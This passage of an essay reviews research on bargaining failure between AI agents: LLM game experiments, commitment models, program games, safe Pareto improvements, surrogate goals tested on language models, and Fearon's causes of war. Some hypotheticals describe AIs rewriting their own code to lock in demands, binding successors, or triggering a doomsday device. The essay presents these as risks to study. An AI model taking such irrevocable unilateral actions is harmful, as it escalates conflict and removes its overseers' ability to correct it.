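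When models saw only a table of payoffs with neutral labels instead of a story, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. The share of games with the best combined payoff fell by 47 percentage points on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rose by 2 in Chicken. Swerving in Chicken therefore seems to depend much less on moral language or a frightening story than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Individual models still changed a great deal in Chicken, where the share rose by 38 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and fell by 47 for Llama 3.2 3B.

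Details that shouldn't matter also affect offers in the Ultimatum Game. Polachek and colleagues told ten models that they already had 493 rupees, and nine then offered less, although earlier wealth had made no clear difference to people in the Indian experiment. Adding a sentence that asked for a human-like decision raised seven models' offers. Many of these models already offered more than people do, so the instruction made them less like people. These shifts make it hard to say what any model's standard of fairness is.

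None of the models in these experiments stood to gain or lose anything. When Araujo and Uhlig raised the stake from $10 to $10,000, they changed only a number in the prompt. In *GT-HarmBench*, the model advised an imaginary official or manager rather than acting for itself. An agent with control over a real budget might be more careful, or it might follow its owner's instructions to get the best price. The experiments show that models respond to the size of an imaginary stake, but not that they would respond the same way to a real one.

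Most of the *GT-HarmBench* results come from copies of the same model playing each other, which makes agreement look easier than it would be between separately built agents. Because no prompt identified the other side, the researchers could pair answers from different models afterward. In these mixed pairs, the share of games with the best combined payoff was 13 percentage points lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma but less than 1 point lower in Chicken. The Chicken result applies when neither side knows whom it is facing, but real agents often would know. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, models changed their offers substantially depending on whether the responder was a person or an AI.

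Behavior also changes from one model version to the next. In Affonso's games of cooperation, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Cooperation rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tests how its agent bargains would have to repeat the test after every upgrade. The newest models in any of these experiments were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Affonso ran each of these three only once per condition, against preset strategies rather than other models.

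## Whether binding commitments prevent bargaining failure or cause it

A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins at Chicken, which illustrates Schelling's point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. But if both drivers do it at once, they crash, which is why pessimists worry about races to commit. Economists have since worked out when both sides will try to commit at the same time, and computer scientists have looked for commitments that leave both sides better off.

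### When both sides try to commit

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's idea in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a simpler version in which two players announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, each player either sticks to its demand or concedes and takes what the other has left. Conceding may have a cost, such as the votes a politician loses by backing down. Each player learns its own cost only after making its demand, and never learns the other's. The cost is either zero or more than the sum at stake. A player with the high cost would rather get nothing than concede, so it is committed.

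Suppose two players are dividing $10, and each has a one-in-five chance of having the high cost of backing down, which commits it to its demand. If both ask for $5, each gets it. Now suppose Row asks for $6 and Column asks for $5. In 64% of cases neither is committed, and both concede. Row accepts $5, Column accepts $4, and they split the remaining $1, so Row gets $5.50. In 16% of cases only Row is committed, and it gets $6. In another 16% only Column is committed, and Row gets $5. In the remaining 4% both are committed and get nothing. Row averages $5.28, more than the $5 it would have got by asking for half.

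| | Column asks for $5 | Column asks for $6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row asks for $5** | $5.00, $5.00 | $4.32, $5.28 |
| **Row asks for $6** | $5.28, $4.32 | $4.80, $4.80 |

Each player does better by asking for $6 whatever the other does, so the choice between these two demands is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both ask for $6, and each loses 20 cents on average because in 4% of cases neither can back down. Crawford found that when the high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Dutta proved this in the simpler version for any probability below one-half. Whatever the probability q of a high cost, there is also an equilibrium in which bargaining fails with probability q², which is 81% when q = 0.9.

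Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic result in 2008. In their model, trying to commit costs a little and succeeds with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on what either player demands. Demanding less therefore doesn't make the other side's commitment less likely to succeed, so both players demand the whole $10. If each attempt succeeds half the time, both succeed in a quarter of negotiations, and neither player gets anything.

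Perfectly reliable commitments can give one player a reason not to commit. A player who is sure that the other will commit to taking everything gains nothing by spending resources to commit as well, so one possible outcome is that only one side commits and takes everything. Another is a high probability of conflict. If commitments sometimes fail, the second player has a reason to try too, because the first player's attempt may not work. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result applies when players can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin.

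Disagreement is less likely in these models if a greedy demand makes the other side more stubborn. If backing down costs $3, a player will refuse a demand for $8, which leaves them only $2, but concede to a demand for $6, which leaves them $4. Dutta studied a version in which the cost can take any value, and both players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If they face the same cost, no equilibrium involves disagreement. The same is true if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough, and an equal split is then an equilibrium.

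Dutta's example is a 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare, who made incompatible public demands about an anti-corruption bill. Hazare attracted so much support that everyone could see retreating would be very damaging for him, and the government backed down. In Dutta's later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately.

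It isn't obvious which model fits AI systems better. An AI whose owner would lose customers if the AI backed down resembles Dutta's politicians. But an AI that has rewritten its code so it can't accept less than 60% is closer to the 2008 model, because the code binds it just as firmly whether the other side asks for 41% or 90%.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments decay at random and allow uncommitted players to make new ones. The players start with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, so they lose time instead of the whole deal. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. An AI that can bind itself permanently could not end such a standoff by letting its own commitment lapse.

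People who get a perfect commitment device use it more gently than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena play an Ultimatum Game over €12, in which the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. Some pairs played the ordinary game. In other pairs, only the responder could first announce a binding minimum, and in the rest, both players could bind themselves at the same time. A selfish responder should demand €10, since the proposer would get only €2 without a deal. The proposer should never commit, because a proposer who waits can see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that.

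Responders committed to about €6.45 on average, and many proposers also committed to half. Responders made ambitious demands less often when the proposer could also commit. By the late rounds, almost every pair that could use commitments reached a deal, while refusals remained common in the ordinary game. Commitments apparently helped these students because most were already aiming near an equal split. The experiment provides little evidence about agents who disagree over what is fair.

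### Programs that read each other

Software can make a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a Prisoner's Dilemma program by the economist Preston McAfee that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, if both players submit this program, they get −1 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. They don't need to trust each other, and neither has to move first.

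The same method works in Chicken, but it supports too many outcomes. If both drivers submit a program that swerves when it meets a copy of itself and otherwise dares, both get 0, and a driver who switches to another program gets at most −1. But the drivers could use a similar pair of programs to have Row dare and Column swerve, or the reverse. Results known as *folk theorems* show that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. In Chicken each driver can guarantee −1, so these commitments can support either driver's favourite outcome.

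If Row's program is written for one outcome and Column's for another, the programs don't match and both players dare. Even two programs written for the same compromise will crash if their code differs and each checks for an exact copy of itself. A failed match in Chicken gives the players the worst outcome in the game, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leaves them at −2, where they would probably have ended up anyway.

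A program can check what another program does rather than how its author wrote it, but the disagreement over the outcome remains. In the meeting example, DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine that each assistant expects the other's program to give in to anyone who unconditionally demands a particular slot. Each assistant then submits a program that always demands the slot that assistant prefers, so no meeting takes place.

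Commitments can also clash because verifying them takes time. In 2026 DiGiovanni gave the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Both may do this before learning that their demands total 120%. Each may also be unwilling to promise to back down after a clash, since that would invite the other to demand more.

### Making failure less costly

Other researchers leave this question open and try to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. They look for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea under that name in 2022. For example, instead of fighting over territory, two parties could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as a war would have. They would have to agree on those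 chances, which may be difficult if both expect to win.

A more elaborate method does not require agreement on what would have happened. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with a version of Chicken in which Column has a third move, Concede.

| | Column dares | Column swerves | Column concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
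| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives Column 0, while swerving gives it 1 or 3, so neither player expects Column to concede. But the players' payoffs total 8 when Column concedes and at most 6 otherwise. If they can make payments to each other, the other player can pay Column to concede, and both can end up better off.

The drivers might still be unable to agree on a single outcome or a coin toss. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5, and no arrangement gives both of them that much. They can instead agree to play a *token game*, in which each secretly writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper and they reveal their papers together. The words matter only because the players have bound themselves in advance to actions that depend on what they wrote.

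| What they write (Row, Column) | What they then do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays it 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | Column concedes and Row pays it 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays it 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 on average |

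Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so a driver still prefers the same choice. Let q be the probability that the other driver dares. In the original game, daring is worth 5 − 14q on average and swerving is worth 3 − 2q, so a driver should dare if q is below 1/6. In the token game, daring is worth 5 − 7q and swerving is worth 4 − q, so the threshold is still 1/6.

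Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that people would play both games the same way. A stubborn driver still dares and a cautious one still swerves. Whatever they choose, neither driver gets less than in the original game. Two drivers who would have crashed get −2 on average instead of −9, although they still haven't agreed on which of them should yield.

The agreement keeps a real chance of a crash, but simply making a crash less harmful could leave both drivers worse off. Suppose they reduced the loss from a crash to 2 and changed nothing else. Daring would then be worthwhile whenever q was below 2/5. In the mixed equilibrium, they would crash in 16% of games instead of about 3%, and each would average 2.2, compared with 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game. Reducing the loss from a crash helps both drivers only if the other payoffs also change so that daring becomes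 no more tempting.

Ordinary Chicken has no spare value like that, because every outcome except the crash already gives the highest possible total, zero. In those outcomes, payments between the drivers can help one driver only by hurting the other, and a formula that leaves all three of those outcomes unchanged must leave the crash unchanged too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. Both drivers agree to swerve whatever they write. If only one writes "Dare", the other pays them 1. If both write "Dare", each pays 10 to the outsider. The drivers' payoffs are the same as in the original game, except that the loss from a crash is now a payment. Before playing, the drivers sell the right to receive that payment and share the proceeds.

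In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers write "Dare" 1% of the time, so the right to receive 20 in that case is worth 0.20. If the outsider pays this much, each driver gains 0.10 and averages 0 instead of −0.10, the same as they would get from an agreed coin toss. The buyer must be unable to influence play, and the drivers must not learn the price until afterward, since they could infer from a high price that the buyer expects both to dare. The drivers must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to behave badly. The method works only if some payment would be as bad for each driver as a crash, and there may be no such payment if the crash stands for nuclear war.

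To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did. But a game often has more than one such improvement, and the players may disagree about which to use. Payments tended to make that disagreement harder to resolve, because they provide more ways to divide the gains. The players therefore face a bargaining problem again, although if they fail to agree, they now just play the original game.

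Token games are practical partly because others can check whether the players kept their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use the example of two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each decides how much of it to claim and whether to send its navy. If they have agreed to act on the result of a token game, everyone can see afterward whether the ships went where they should, without looking inside either government's decision-making. Courts can punish a breach, and so can a loss of reputation.

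### Renegotiation

Programs that can read each other have another way to reduce the harm from bargaining failure. A *renegotiation program* works out what would happen if both sides followed their usual strategies. If they would reach a deal, it leaves that deal in place. If they would clash, it proposes an outcome that is better for both and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one.

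In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands 50% of the weight for its own values and the other demands 80%. If they reach no deal, the second AI triggers a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still reach no deal, but they then fight for control without using the device, which is still bad but less bad for both.

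The two programs may not propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. They prove that, under certain assumptions, agents lose nothing by adding enough outcomes to guarantee each side a minimum payoff. That minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In ordinary Chicken it is −1, the payoff from swerving while the other driver dares. Two drivers who each demanded that the other swerve could therefore get −1 each instead of −10, for example by accepting a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of a crash and a nine-in-ten chance that both swerve.

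The guarantee gives each player no more than it would get by surrendering completely, because if Row would accept a fallback that gave Column more than that, Column might hold out to get it. In the $10 game this minimum is zero, which the players get without a deal anyway, so the guarantee is worth nothing. But if refusal means a war that leaves each side with -10, a guarantee of zero makes each of them better off by 10.

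The proof assumes that programs can read each other's code exactly and that each player is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can sometimes end up with only the minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. Their result limits how bad a failure can be, but doesn't ensure a good deal.

### Surrogate goals

Some bargaining failures begin with a threat. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and harms Bob. Bob could protect himself by giving the agent a *surrogate goal*, which is to prevent something harmless as hard as it tries to prevent real harm to Bob. For example, the agent might try as hard to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money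 as to prevent her from spending it on the advertisements.

Alice can now threaten to burn the money. The threat costs her the same and is as likely to work, so she loses no bargaining power. But if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

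Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if both work equally well. Bob can give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat. The small risk is that someone who doesn't know about the surrogate goal may keep making harmful threats, and Bob's agent will then refuse more of them.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the second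 threat exactly as often as it gave in to the first before it had that goal.

The simplest method was to explain the goal in the prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. A third method used separate prompts for three steps: checking whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewriting any such threat as the ordinary threat it replaced, and making a decision after seeing only the rewritten version. The model making the decision didn't know that the real threat was harmless, so it couldn't take the threat less seriously for that reason. The researchers also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for the rewriting step.

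Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-prompt method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. These side effects matter because an agent that tried to stop money from burning even when nobody was making a threat would serve its user poorly.

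Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-prompt method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, and newer models may follow a simple prompt better. More importantly, the experiment tested only how the target of a threat responds, not whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat.

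### Reasons these methods might fail

Agents may demand more when they know that conflict will harm them less. Token games and surrogate goals preserve the incentives within a given dispute, but they can change the decisions that an agent, or the company building it, makes beforehand. Suppose two companies expect their AIs to use the token game for Chicken with Concede, so each trains its AI always to dare. Each AI then averages −2. Without the token game, the companies might have built more cautious agents that both swerved and got 3 each.

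An agent that anticipates this may refuse to take part unless it can tell that the other side hasn't raised its demands. DiGiovanni considers two conditions. The weaker one is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. The stricter one is that its demands also don't depend on whether it *expected* the counterpart to take part. Oesterheld points out that the stricter condition could be hard to meet, since knowing that a surrogate goal will be available in twenty years could affect decisions throughout that time.

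It may help for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. When it then decides what to demand, it still has something to lose if a threat targets what it cares about. If its owner instead fixes the demands first, knowing that any threat will be harmless, they are chosen by someone with no stake in the threat.

Trust is another difficulty. If Alice doubts that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, she will threaten Bob's business instead, and the surrogate goal won't protect him. She would have to verify how the agent makes decisions, which is much harder than checking afterward whether someone made a payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld doubt that such transparency is possible when the decisions happen in people's minds. Token games need less transparency, but both sides still have to believe that a court, reputation or some other means of enforcement will hold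 the loser to the agreement.

Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask. A different mistake would be to commit to a bargaining strategy so early or so rigidly that no later agreement can alter it.

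*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan to test whether language models recommend commitments like these or overlook safe Pareto improvements that would help. DiGiovanni is wary of teaching models to put off all commitments, because that could delay the helpful ones too.

Critics reply that powerful AIs will work this out without help. DiGiovanni mostly accepts this, but argues that general progress may not make AIs reason carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain. DiGiovanni's informal impression in 2026 was that models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they could help with some of the research and might soon help with much more.

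The critics' reply is stronger against the claim that humans must work out the details than against the worry about early mistakes. A very capable AI could probably work through the mathematics of token games in moments, but it couldn't undo a binding demand that a less capable predecessor had already made.

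## What two one-move games leave out

Each driver in Chicken has one move, and the Ultimatum Game ends after one offer and one answer. Real negotiators can make counteroffers, explain what they want, ask a mediator for help, or fight a little and then talk again. A critic can argue that deals fail in these games only because the rules forbid these ways of rescuing them. The rules also leave out much of what makes real bargaining hard. Both players know all the payoffs, so neither can bluff about its strength, and neither can break a deal it has made. If bluffs and broken promises cause most wars, games that exclude both may be a poor guide to how wars start.

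### Fearon's three explanations of war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the best-known account of how rational states end up at war, and clashing demands play almost no part in it. Fearon asks why two states would fight when war is costly and they should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer.

Suppose North and South dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, North has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 20. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to North and 40 − 20 = 20 to South, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives North between 40 and 80. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Such a range always exists if both sides agree on the odds, can divide the territory as finely as they like, and don't prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value.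 Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might still fail to agree: private information, inability to commit and indivisible stakes.

Private information matters because each side has a reason to lie about it. Suppose North knows that war would cost South either 5 or 35, with equal probability, but not which. War is worth 35 to South at the lower cost and 5 at the higher. North can offer 35, which South will accept either way, and keep 65. If North offers 5 instead, there is an even chance that South accepts and North keeps 95. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 40 to North. The low offer is worth 67.5 to North on average, more than the 65 it could keep for certain, so North makes the low offer despite the even chance of war.

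North can't solve this by asking South what war would cost it, because even if the cost were high, South would say it was low, to get 35 instead of 5. Fearon gives the example of 21 July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state may have to do something that a less determined state would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself bring war closer.

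Sometimes a state can't convince a rival of its strength without revealing information that would weaken it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his own side had an even chance. Japan had better information about both armies. But Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

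Hidden information therefore makes failure more likely than in the $10 game, where rational players who know each other's payoffs always reach a deal. AI systems may be better than states at proving what they know. If a low-cost South could prove its cost, North would offer it 35. If South gave no proof, North would infer that its cost was high, so North would make an acceptable offer in both cases. But proof can also expose a weakness that the other side could exploit. Clifton suggests that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what is needed to reach a deal.

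States can go to war even when neither is hiding anything, because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight face to face, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage, or when one of them is growing stronger. A rising state might promise to stay moderate, but once it is strong it has no reason to do so. The declining state may attack now because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

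*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calculates how large the shift in power must be to cause war. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the territory's value, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers war when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Neither Chicken nor the Ultimatum Game includes such a shift, so here too the simple games understate the danger.

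### The cause missing from Fearon's list

Deals that give North between 40 and 80 are better for both sides than war, but that doesn't determine which deal they will choose. North would like 80, and South would like North to have only 40. If North has committed to taking at least 70 and South to taking at least 50, they will fight, even if they agree about the odds, know each other's costs and would keep any promise they made. None of Fearon's three explanations covers incompatible demands like these.

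Fearon avoids the question in his own bargaining model by letting one state make a single demand that the other must accept or fight over. With full information, the first state demands everything up to the point where the other would rather fight, which is 80 if North makes the demand. The deal is therefore selected by adopting the classical answer to the Ultimatum Game. The formula also implies that a more destructive war widens the range of deals both sides would prefer to fighting. If war cost each side 40 instead of 20, North's share could be anything from 20 to 100.

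Clifton, with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, published a longer list of causes in 2022, building on Fearon's.

| Cause of conflict | Fearon | Clifton |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes | Yes, if the parties can't or won't disclose it |
| Inability to commit | Yes | Yes |
| Indivisible stakes | Possible in principle, but rarely convincing | Only if the parties can't use a lottery |
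| Both settle for an equilibrium that is worse for both | Far-fetched between two states that can talk | Possible, but unlikely |
| Miscoordination | Not listed | Yes |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | Not listed | Possible, but implausible |

In Chicken, the example of miscoordination, both drivers dare because each thinks the other will probably swerve. Fearon discusses coordination only in the Stag Hunt, where both hunters want the same outcome and a conversation should be enough for them to coordinate. In Chicken, a conversation may only confirm that each driver wants the other to swerve.

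The two lists also differ because they use "rational" in different senses. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate of any probability. By that standard, two states with the same facts that disagree about who would win are making errors of reasoning. Clifton requires only that agents do what is best given their own beliefs, even if they are mistaken about what the other will do. If advanced AIs meet Fearon's stricter standard, miscoordination may add little to the older list. If they meet only Clifton's, it may be the hardest cause to remove. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, point out that AIs could overcome some of the well-studied causes with tools such as conditional commitments.

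Some writing about AI still uses the older list. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* section names shifts in power, information problems and indivisible stakes. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

### Counteroffers

If a responder can answer a bad offer with one of its own, refusing no longer destroys the money. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns making offers until one accepts. They lose value only through delay, because a dollar in the next round is worth d dollars now, where the *discount factor* d is between 0 and 1.

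A proposer gets some share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer dx and keeps 1 − dx. Every proposer is in the same position, so 1 − dx = x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). The responder gets d/(1 + d) and accepts at once.

With $10 to divide and d = 0.9, the proposer gets $5.26 and the responder $4.74. At d = 0.5, the proposer gets $6.67. At d = 0, a later deal is worth nothing to either player, so the proposer takes everything, as in the Ultimatum Game. As d approaches 1, the split approaches $5 each, even though neither player cares about fairness.

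Patience matters more than who makes the first offer. If the players' discount factors differ, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the proposer's factor and d₂ is the responder's. A proposer with a factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets $7.14 of $10, but with the factors reversed the proposer gets $3.57.

The model depends on the same backward reasoning as the $1 offer. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that without it, every split is still a Nash equilibrium, because each player can propose the same division every time and refuse anything less. Subgame perfection excludes this, because a player who expects $5 tomorrow should accept slightly less today. But if two players have bound themselves to take at least $6 each, they can exchange offers forever without agreeing. The result also assumes that there are only two players and that they know each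 other's discount factors. Ray's lecture notes describe how, with three players and a discount factor above one-half, punishments can be strong enough to support many outcomes, including wasteful ones.

In Rubinstein's model, the players just wait between offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* lets them play another game while they disagree, as a union and a company might during a strike, and finds that fully rational players with no secrets can then delay agreement. If players can instead commit to a share before each round at a small cost, *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* predicts that the advantage passes to the responder, leaving the proposer with $4.74 at d = 0.9. People don't follow Rubinstein's prediction exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that rationality, learning and fairness all affected the outcome, and that players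 tended to refuse unequal offers.

Counteroffers still make a total loss less likely than in the Ultimatum Game. At d = 0.9, one refusal costs the two players a tenth of the money instead of all of it. This helps only players who can change their demands and survive the delay.

### Limited wars

States can also fight a small war and then resume negotiating. In response to this objection, Torges argues that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make further negotiation impossible. Hidden information would also make failure more likely than it is in the simple game.

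A limited war can reveal some of that information. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, treats fighting as part of the bargaining. In the earlier example, if South fights rather than accept an offer of 5, North learns that South's cost is low and can raise its offer to 35.

Wars often continue long after both sides should have learned this much. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that rebels and governments usually understand each other's strength and determination after a few years. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Learning more can even lead to war. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

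Limited fighting therefore makes disaster less likely when ignorance is the main obstacle to agreement and the early losses are small. It helps little when the parties can't trust each other's promises, and not at all when the first battle would end the conflict.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Two states can't each have all of a holy site, and they may be unwilling to share it. Fearon doubts that this problem explains many wars, because one side can usually offer the other money or something else in exchange. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

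Powell goes further, arguing that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. A war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also harms both sides, so they could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the harm. Suppose the prize is worth 100, North has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the war | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
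| Simulate it with a lottery at the same odds | 60 | 40 |
| Lose the lottery and accept the result | 0 | 0 |
| Lose the lottery and fight anyway | 40 | 20 |

Both sides gain 20 by simulating the war with a lottery. But after the draw, the loser would do better to fight than to accept nothing. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is inability to commit. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

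The two sides don't have to agree exactly on the odds. If war costs each side 20 and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each values war at 40 and would prefer an even lottery. At these costs, some lottery is acceptable to both unless their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. But many lotteries may be acceptable. When both put North's chance at 60%, any lottery that gives North a chance between 40% and 80% is better for both than war. North will want the top of that range and South the bottom, so they still have to bargain over the lottery's odds.

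An indivisible prize makes bargaining failure more likely when the parties can't enforce the result of a random draw for it. If they can, their position is roughly the same as it would be with a divisible prize.

### Coin flips and recommended moves

In Chicken, the loser of a coin toss has a good reason to respect the result, because crashing is worse than giving way. A toss that both drivers can see prevents crashes by picking one of the game's two pure equilibria. Neither driver gains by disobeying it if the other obeys, so they don't need a contract. The loser of the lottery over the holy site, by contrast, fights because war is still worth something to it.

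A mediator can do the same job by telling each player privately what to do. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested this with 192 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. In its version of Chicken, both players get 7 if they swerve and 0 if they crash, and a player who dares alone gets 9 while the other gets 3. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The players knew how the computer drew its recommendations and were free to ignore them.

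| Recommendations | Crashes if everyone obeyed | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 15.9% |
| Coin flip: one dares, the other swerves | 0% | 11.3% |
| Equal chances of either player daring alone or both swerving | 0% | 14.0% |
| Both swerve 80% of the time, otherwise one dares | 0% | 16.9% |
| Both dare 20% of the time, otherwise one dares | 20% | 19.2% |

Without recommendations, people crashed almost exactly as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts (16%). The coin flip removed less than a third of the crashes. Players followed recommendations to swerve 78% of the time and recommendations to dare only 57% of the time.

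The players seem to have considered whether the advice made sense. When the computer usually told both players to swerve, a player told to swerve could be 89% sure that the other had been told the same. If the other player obeyed, daring was worth 8 on average and swerving about 6.6. These recommendations would have given everyone the highest average payoff if followed, but they had no significant effect on the overall pattern of play.

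Players also need to believe that the other side will follow its recommendation. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* reports another experiment, in which students were reluctant to follow some of the private recommendations they received when they played against other people, but followed them when they played against robots that always complied. They followed them even when another person received the robot's earnings, so doubt about the opponent explains their reluctance better than dislike of an unequal result. AI systems that could verify each other's compliance might therefore benefit more from a coin flip than these students did.

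The drivers would first have to agree to flip the coin. With the payoffs used here for Chicken, the coin flip is worth 0 to each driver. Daring is worth 1 − 11q, where q is the chance that the other driver dares, so a driver who thinks that chance is below one in eleven would rather dare than flip. If both drivers put it at 5%, as in the pessimists' example, both refuse the coin and crash. A mediator makes failure less likely when players are unsure who will yield, but helps little when each expects to win.

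### When refusal starts a fight

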